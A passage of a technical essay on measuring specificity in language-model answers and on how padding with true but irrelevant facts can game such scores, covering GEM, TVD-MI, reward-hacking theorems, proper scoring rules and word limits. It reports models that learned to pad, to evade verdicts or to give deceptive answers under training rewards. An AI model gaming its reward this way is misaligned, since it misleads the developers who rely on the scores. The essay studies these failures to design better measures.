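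share of the reference's statements that the candidate supports − share of the unrelated references' statements that it supports

The first term is ordinary recall, and the second removes credit for remarks that would fit almost any task. The critic, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 20 manipulation tests when it graded the same kinds of texts directly, so the improvement must come from the question it was asked.

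The perfect results on manipulation don't by themselves show that a score works, because a score that gave every text the same number would never rise and so would also pass all 30 tests. TVD-MI failed 15 of the degradation tests, which suggests that it passes the manipulation tests partly because it is insensitive. The statement-level score is more convincing because it also detected 34 of the 37 degradations. The three it missed were texts written from limited context, in one summarization dataset and both question-answering datasets. In the question-answering datasets, the limited context was only the question, and a capable model may have written good answers from that.

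The judges had the opposite problem with these texts. On medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the texts 1.18 standard deviations higher than the original answers. All four judges also rewarded hedging, raising their scores by 0.30 to 0.79 standard deviations when a model rewrote answers to long-form questions in noncommittal language. Some of that increase may reflect better writing, since rephrasing alone also raised most judges' scores. The statement-level score didn't change, so it neither rewarded nor penalized vague wording on that dataset.

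The judges still matched human ratings better than the statement-level score did. On the four datasets with human ratings, the best judge's rank correlation with them ranged from 0.32 to 0.63, compared with 0.20 to 0.47 for the statement-level score. A developer ranking ordinary answers might reasonably prefer a judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues argue that agreement with people and resistance to gaming are separate requirements.

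### Two bits, one of them useless

A small example shows what the guarantee does and doesn't cover. Suppose a reference contains two independent facts, each equally likely to have been true or false. One answers the question and the other is irrelevant. The four possible references each have a probability of 1/4.

A candidate that reports only the irrelevant fact rules out two of the four possible references, which raises the probability of the true one from 1/4 to 1/2. It scores log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) = 1 bit. A candidate that reports only the answer also rules out two references and scores 1 bit.

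| What the candidate reports | Shannon information | Given a synopsis with the irrelevant fact | Total-variation information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| The irrelevant fact | 1 bit | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.75 |
| A fact that isn't in the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The answer and a fact that isn't in the reference | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |

Switching to total variation doesn't help. A critic that checks for a matching fact correctly identifies every same-source pair and half of the shuffled pairs, whichever of the two facts the candidate reports.

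A synopsis helps if it contains the padding and leaves out the answer. A reader who already knows the irrelevant fact learns nothing from a candidate that repeats it, so the padder's score falls to 0 bits, while the candidate that answers the question still scores 1 bit. If the synopsis contained the answer instead of the padding, the padder would score 1 bit and the candidate that answers the question would score 0.

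The fourth row is an improvement on counting supported claims, because a true fact that isn't in the reference adds nothing to the score, however surprising it is. The last row shows that including such a fact doesn't lower the score either.

The statement-level score shows the same pattern on Answers B and C from the first section. B settles whether the bridge is safe to reopen, while C only lists basic facts such as the opening year and the numbers of cables and lanes. Suppose a brief reference makes three statements: the bridge is unsafe, it has eight main cables, and two of them have lost 30% of their steel. A fuller reference adds the opening year and the number of lanes. If neither answer supports anything in the unrelated references, the scores are as follows.

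| Candidate | Brief reference | Fuller reference |
|---|---|---|
| Answer B | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Answer C | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Answer B followed by C's facts | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the brief reference, B scores much higher than C, whereas no count of supported claims would have ranked B above C. With the fuller reference, they tie. The combined answer scores highest or ties for highest in both cases, as the data-processing inequality requires, because B is a trimmed version of it. The score has no precision term, so each of C's facts earns credit if the reference happens to mention it and incurs no penalty if it doesn't.

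Real reviews may show the same effect. When Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues had language models review papers, several large models scored higher than the human reviewers on GEM and on GEM-S with the abstract as the synopsis. When the team added the strengths and weaknesses stated by the papers' authors to the synopsis, the human reviewers scored highest. The team suspects that strong models repeat the authors' own points, while people leave out points the authors have already made. A review that lists all of those points will match whichever ones the reference mentions.

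### The missing padding test

None of the six manipulations in the 2026 comparison adds true but irrelevant details about the item being judged. Rephrasing and shifting opinions change how a text presents its existing content, and the added filler is the same for every text, so it carries no information about a particular reference. A fair test would add the bridge's opening year to an answer about its safety, or a paper's batch size to a review of its argument. The 30 passes are therefore evidence that this kind of scoring resists empty padding and polished wording, but not that it resists the kind of padding that appeared in training on verified claims.

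The earlier GEM experiments used rephrasing and stock sentences too. Their cleaning step would probably have removed most particulars anyway, since its instructions exclude specific details such as a paper's topics, methods and findings. That protects GEM from padding with such details, but it also removes useful ones. A complaint about a particular missing experiment might become "The reviewer criticizes the experiments." After this step, GEM measures whether two reviewers made similar judgments, but it can't measure how specific those judgments were.

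Robertson and Koyejo say they didn't test this kind of attack. They describe an agent that adds as much detail about the source as it can, regardless of usefulness, and note that this could raise the measured overlap while making the text worse for people. Their theorem doesn't cover this agent because it does more than rewrite what it has. The critic's prompt could even encourage adding such detail, since the first kind of evidence it lists is "shared specific details, facts, or entities".

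Some of their writing instructions resemble padding, but they don't amount to a test of it. One set of peer reviews dwells on minor notation and formatting, and another on implementation details. Robertson and Koyejo classified both as good-faith variations in style, so a score did better if it ranked them above the deceptive and lazy reviews. In translation, one of the "faithful" instructions was to add numerical or statistical information where possible. For news summaries, they classified as deceptive an instruction to focus on minor details and play down the main story. But the main results pool it with instructions to falsify or omit facts, so they don't show how well TVD-MI detected it.

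### Estimation error and training

The data-processing inequality applies to the true mutual information, but evaluators only have estimates. Xu, Lu and colleagues show that if the estimate is within ε of the true value for the original texts and for every manipulated version, no manipulation can raise the expected score by more than 2ε. They point out that ε may be large for unusual texts, which a critic or language model handles less reliably.

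Their own results sometimes violate the inequality. Compressing answers to medical questions to about a tenth of their length can't have added information about the references, but it raised TVD-MI by 0.34 standard deviations. On a set of 2026 conference reviews, five of the six manipulations raised GEM significantly, though the increases were small. Rephrasing raised GEM by 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the scores Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave as a judge.

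The comparison used only fixed manipulations, but training would favor texts on which the estimate is too high. Xu, Lu and colleagues propose tests in which an adversary looks for changes that raise the score without adding relevant information.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, trained a model on nearly the same quantity as GEM. Several copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered each question. An answer's score was how much it raised the probability that a 135-million-parameter language model assigned to the other copies' answers. The team first trained Llama to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, without using labels for correctness, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Choosing the preferred answers with a judge about 50 times the size of the scoring model worked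 less well.

This is encouraging evidence that the score can survive some training pressure. But the team measured whether the final answers were correct, and adding irrelevant facts to a correct answer doesn't make it incorrect. Their theorem also covers only a participant who deviates alone, and they leave open the question of collusion.

### When the references contain the same padding

If most writers mention a bridge's opening year, most references will contain it, and a candidate answer will earn credit for including it. Comparing the candidate with unrelated references removes the credit for stock phrases but not for the opening year, because each bridge has a different one.

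Economists know a version of this problem from peer prediction, a family of methods that pay people according to how well their reports predict other people's. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) consider people who are supposed to evaluate items carefully, such as students grading each other's assignments. If the participants can coordinate on something easy to observe about each item, such as a text label or a picture, these methods always allow an outcome in which nobody does the real evaluation. For answers about bridges, the basic facts in an encyclopedia entry are an obvious thing to coordinate on.

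*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game and saw what each combination of reports would pay. They soon began to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid more. Workers with no incentive to tell the truth were more truthful. Copies of one language model can reach a similar result without negotiating, because they already share habits about what to mention.

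References by other models are therefore risky. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues warn that if every reference came from GPT-4o, their method might unfairly rank GPT-4o first. Robertson and Koyejo's scores for peer reviews may be an example. Their method compared each review mainly with reviews by GPT-4o-mini, and genuine human reviews scored lower than the model's lazy ones.

Human-written references can have faults too. *REBEAL* (2026), a test of translation scores, is based on the principle that a good score should discount the corrupted parts of a reference by ignoring meaningless content, such as typographical noise, and checking plausible content against the source. A mutual information score does neither, because it gives equal weight to every bit of information in the reference.

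An evaluator could trim each reference to the statements that answer the question, which would turn the fuller bridge reference into the brief one. But an evaluator who can do that reliably already has a trusted answer and could compare the candidate's verdict with it directly. Gao and colleagues similarly concluded that when trusted evaluators can check some of the items, paying people for agreeing with those checks gives stronger incentives, with fewer checks, than a large set of peer-prediction methods.

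## Whether any measure of specificity can resist padding

Each of the defences described so far stops some kinds of padding but not others. This may be because nobody has found the right design yet, or because no design can work. For one large group of measures, a short proof shows which explanation is correct.

### One text for every question

Suppose a score s(a) depends only on the answer, a, and not on the question. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many possible texts, so at least one of them, a*, has the highest score. For every question and every possible answer to it,

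s(a*) ≥ s(a)

A model that replies to everything with a* therefore gets the highest possible average score. This text may happen to answer a few questions, but it is entirely padding for the rest. Without a maximum length, there may be no single best text, but a fixed text can still score arbitrarily close to the upper limit.

The proof covers counts of names and numbers, word rarity by itself, SpeciTeller and the rubric for technical documentation. It also covers factual precision, the detail level and F1@K with a preset K, as long as the program ignores the question when it looks up evidence for each claim. Meta's team imagined a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question, and that article is a text of this kind. Adding Core in its default form doesn't help, because Core then ignores the question too.

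A score that uses only part of the question has a similar weakness. If it uses only the subject, the same reply gets the highest score for every question about that subject. For example, a program that accepts only claims found in a bridge's encyclopedia entry would score the same reply highest for "Is the bridge safe to reopen?" and "Who designed the bridge?"

The proof does not cover rubrics, relevance filters, judges that see the question, or comparisons with a reference answer. These measures can still fail if they take the question into account but give it too little weight, as Meta's reward did with its bonus of 0.1.

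Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that did not depend on the question. The reward was a weighted sum of three standardized counts, which were citations (weight 1), legal jargon (0.7) and words (0.3). They prove that a model that never commits to "yes" or "no" earns at least as much on average as any model with the same average counts. The proof assumes that a model can write equally long and citation-filled text whether or not it gives a verdict. Under that assumption, a long text that ends in "yes" earns exactly as much as one with no verdict, so evasion loses no reward but has an advantage only over shorter or plainer answers.

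### What the theorems on reward hacking imply

A model in training may never come across the best fixed text, so it is also worth knowing when smaller increases in a score can do harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied this for finite Markov decision processes. These are models of step-by-step decisions with finitely many states and actions, in which the odds of the next state depend only on the current state and action. For a language model with a length limit, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is the average total reward of policy π. Two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

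J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the first reward and lowers the second.

Their main theorem is that, over the set of all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies close to the best one, or to nearly deterministic ones.

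The bridge answers show why the condition is so strict. Answer A is vague, Answer B gives a verdict and a reason, and Answer C lists basic facts. Suppose a greatly improved score gives A 0, C 0.6 and B 1, while their real values to the reader are 0, 0.2 and 1. The score ranks the three answers correctly. But a model that always writes C scores 0.6 and is worth 0.2, while a model that writes A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on both. Training that moved from the second model to the first would raise the score and harm the reader, so the score and the real value form a hackable pair. Always writing B would still both score highest and serve the reader best. The theorem rules out a guarantee that no training step will raise the score while lowering the real value, but it doesn't determine where training ends.

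For a finite set of policies, however, every reward has an unhackable partner that neither ranks the policies exactly as the original does nor treats them all as equal, provided at least two of the policies behave differently. A real network stores its parameters with finite precision, so this theorem arguably fits it better. But the proof finds the partner by turning at least one strict preference into a tie, so the partner may be almost a copy of the true reward, and someone who could write it down would hardly need a substitute.

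One of their examples applies to counting claims. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. A reward of 1 per room never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the owner prefers a clean kitchen (3) to a clean attic and bedroom (2.5), while the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) than the kitchen (1). Counting claims equally fails in the same way whenever one claim matters more than two others together, as a verdict on the bridge's safety does.

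Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a more alarming conclusion from different assumptions:

- The world has L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility is continuous and rises strictly with each of them.
- A continuous constraint, which also rises strictly with each attribute, limits which states are possible. Each attribute has a minimum.
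- The score is a continuous function of fewer than L attributes and rises strictly with each of those.
- The optimizer raises the score as far as the constraint allows.

If the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its minimum, because giving up some of it frees resources for one that is scored. A second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this to be disastrous. For every level of utility, the possible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Optimizing any incomplete score then eventually drives utility down to any chosen level, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

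Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy this condition if utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and every attribute uses up resources at no less than some fixed rate. Here, diminishing returns means that the utility gained per unit of resource never rises as an attribute grows, and tends to zero.

An answer with a word limit fits the first theorem fairly well. The limit forces a tradeoff between concrete facts and help with the question, so if the score counts only facts, words that help without stating a fact should disappear. The fit is imperfect because some facts, such as the loss of steel, are also helpful. The second theorem fits less well, since helpfulness probably can't fall without limit. A list of bridge facts is useless to someone asking about safety, but it isn't arbitrarily harmful.

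*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model and gives conditions under which even a score that covers everything people care about can have catastrophic results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to keep changing the score. If it always includes the attributes that matter most at the moment, and the optimizer moves slowly and wastes nothing, utility is guaranteed to improve as long as some attributes matter more than others. For padding, this would mean reading answers throughout training and revising the reward when filler appears.

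### How much optimization a score can bear

Skalse and colleagues themselves warn that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore measure a score against what the starting model already does. They assume that the score and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, on that model's behaviour. Hacking occurs if optimizing the score leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. Their theorem gives a lower bound:

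true gain ≥ (1/r) × (score gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the starting model. The quantity χ² measures how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the starting model's, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The theorem also requires that the new model never do anything the starting model had no chance of doing.

Suppose a developer keeps only the top-scoring share of a model's answers to a question. Keeping one answer in n makes each survivor n times as likely, which gives χ² = n − 1. If the scores follow a normal curve, the theorem guarantees an improvement only above these correlations:

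| Answers kept | χ² | Score gain | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Top tenth | 9 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Top hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | 0.96 |

Even the best judge in the comparison by Xu and colleagues had a rank correlation of at most 0.63 with human ratings. Rank correlation isn't quite the quantity in the theorem, but a value that low would guarantee little benefit from even the mildest selection. But the bound describes the worst case, in which the highest-scoring answers are disproportionately padded. If the score's errors were random noise, selection would help at any positive correlation.

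Limits on drift also worked in practice in one chatbot experiment. Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the score and a larger one to stand in for the true reward. Without a limit, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16, but it rose to 16.94 with a penalty on χ² and to 16.81 with the penalty developers normally use. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* also penalized drift, but its models still padded, so the strength of the limit evidently matters.

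*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. Padding would then have to score well under all of them, including any that penalize it. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cautions that optimizing less doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and that picking the best of many outputs after training is also optimization.

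### Scoring the reader's forecast

Another approach is to score what a reader can do with the details rather than the details themselves. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, took trivia questions with known answers and rewrote each as an open request for a paragraph on the topic. A reader then saw the original question and the model's paragraph, and gave probabilities for the possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that giving honest probabilities maximizes the expected score.

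Suppose someone who gives the bridge a 50% chance of being unsafe reads one of the following answers, and an inspection later shows that it is unsafe. With logarithms to base 2, the scores are:

| Answer | Reader's probability of "unsafe" | Score | Gain from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (vague) | 50% | −1.00 | 0 |
| B (verdict and reason) | 95% | −0.07 | 0.93 |
| C (basic facts) | 50% | −1.00 | 0 |
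| B followed by C's facts | 95% | −0.07 | 0.93 |
| A confident "Yes, it is safe" | 5% | −4.32 | −3.32 |

C's opening year and length don't change the forecast, so they don't change the score, whether they stand alone or follow a good answer. The score also separates a confident right answer from a confident wrong one, which the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues couldn't do. It rewards writers for reporting their uncertainty accurately, since a writer with good reason to put the risk at 70% gains 0.12 bits on average by reporting that figure and loses 0.35 by claiming 95%.

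For an ideal reader, the average gain is the mutual information between the answer and the outcome, so the data-processing inequality applies here too. This measure uses the outcome in place of GEM's reference text, which might contain the same padding. More information still never lowers the average gain. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) includes a lemma that when forecasters share the same prior beliefs, the one with more information has the higher expected score under a proper scoring rule.

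This approach removes the reward for padding without penalizing it, so harmless generalities can remain. In a biography by Band and colleagues' model, the writer is "certain" that the Formula 1 designer Rory Byrne has had a profound impact on the cars. Band and colleagues also found that their models' biographies contained a higher proportion of less precise claims. The developer still decides what counts as padding, but does so by choosing questions instead of sorting facts. If the reader must also forecast when the bridge opened, for example, C's opening year earns credit.

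A measure that relies on a reader can also be gamed by exploiting the reader's mistakes. Band and colleagues trained small models to act as readers, and penalized the writing model for drifting from its starting version so that it wouldn't learn to exploit the readers' mistakes. In a later test with human readers, forecasts based on the trained model's text were better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities matched how often the answers were right. Accuracy was as good as that of a model trained for factuality alone.

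*ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) applies proper scoring rules to students' reviews of each other's homework. A language model condenses the instructor's reviews of an assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct, and records how often each point holds. For each point on the list, it then marks a student's review as positive, negative or not mentioning it. A formula compares these marks with the instructor's review of the same homework.

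Suppose the base case is correct in 20% of submissions. Not mentioning it scores 0.5. Correctly reporting that it is right, which is the surprising verdict, scores 1, and correctly reporting that it is wrong scores 0.625. A false "right" scores 0.375 and a false "wrong" scores 0. Guessing either way then averages 0.5, the same as silence. (The printed formula swaps the last two values. Taken literally, it would give 0.575 on average to a student who always wrote "wrong".)

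Remarks that match none of the points have no effect on this score. In a kind of converse to the fixed-text argument, Wu and Hartline also prove that a review written without looking at the homework can't have a higher expected score than saying nothing, even if it exploits the language model's mistakes. The guarantee doesn't cover a student who looks at the homework and then pads the review, unless the language model makes no mistakes.

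Easy remarks can still earn credit if the instructor also makes them. Wu and Hartline call these "cheap signals", give a submission's length as an example, and keep only the two topics with the most points. The number of points is a rough guide to importance, since an instructor might have many small complaints about notation. In three classes, one filtered version had rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.65 with students' overall grades, compared with 0.47 to 0.55 for the instructor's scores of the written reviews. The classes had only 12 to 24 reviewers each.

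These methods require someone to know the outcome. Band and colleagues needed trivia answers, and Wu and Hartline needed the instructor's reviews. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) also scores reports against the actual state of each point. Evaluators often lack this information. They can wait for the outcome of a forecast, but waiting may not help with a question that no examiner can answer. Peer prediction does not need an outcome, but the reports it compares can contain the same padding.

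Labels for some questions may help with others. Training on trivia also improved calibration on science questions, biomedical questions and biographies. But we can't tell from these calibration results whether resistance to padding transfers in the same way.

### Word limits

A developer can set a word limit without knowing any outcomes. Once an answer reaches the limit, adding padding means removing other words. *From Sparse to Dense* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) tested how much detail people want at a fixed length. GPT-4 wrote a vague summary of a news article, then rewrote it four times without making it longer, each time adding one to three named entities relevant to the main story. Four of the researchers picked the best of the five versions for each of 100 articles, and GPT-4 rated every version from 1 to 5.

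| Version | Entities | Entities per token | First-place votes | GPT-4's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.089 | 8.3% | 4.41 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 0.129 | 30.8% | 4.58 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 0.148 | 23.0% | 4.57 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 0.158 | 22.5% | 4.61 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 0.167 | 15.5% | 4.58 |

The vaguest version did worst, but the densest came second to last. The median choice was version 3, about as dense as human-written summaries (0.151). The four raters agreed very little (0.112, where 0 is chance), so the exact peak is unreliable. GPT-4's overall rating barely changed after version 2, although its coherence rating fell from 4.96 to 4.61 between the first version and the last.

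Density alone doesn't explain which additions helped, because the count of entities rises in both of the following examples. In a summary about a disputed penalty in a football match, readers preferred the version that added Liverpool and its goalscorers. In one about a cyberattack on the broadcaster TV5Monde, they preferred the version without the number of homes the channel reaches and the name of a partner organization. Adams and colleagues blame awkward compression for the second result, but the added facts also give no information about the attack.

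A word limit can even favour padding, because bare facts take few words. Answer B uses 13 words to make two claims, while the fragment "Opened 1974; 412 metres long; eight main cables; four lanes" makes four claims in ten. Under a 13-word limit, a count of supported claims would still rank the fragment first.

Sahoo and Shenk's legal model shows how much harm a length limit can do when the reward doesn't depend on the question. Their reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, but the model could write only 256 tokens. Its replies grew from about 136 tokens early in training to an average of 250 in the second half. The prompt required the verdict on the last line, so the limit often cut it off. The share of replies with a properly formatted verdict fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy over all 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The model may also have learned to avoid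 giving verdicts, and Sahoo and Shenk say testing it with a higher limit would separate the two explanations.

A word limit should work better with a score that padding can't raise. B gets the same forecast score with or without C's facts added at the end. If the limit is so tight that adding C's facts leaves no room for the verdict, the padded version loses. But somebody has to choose the limit for each kind of question, and 13 words would be far too few for a biography.
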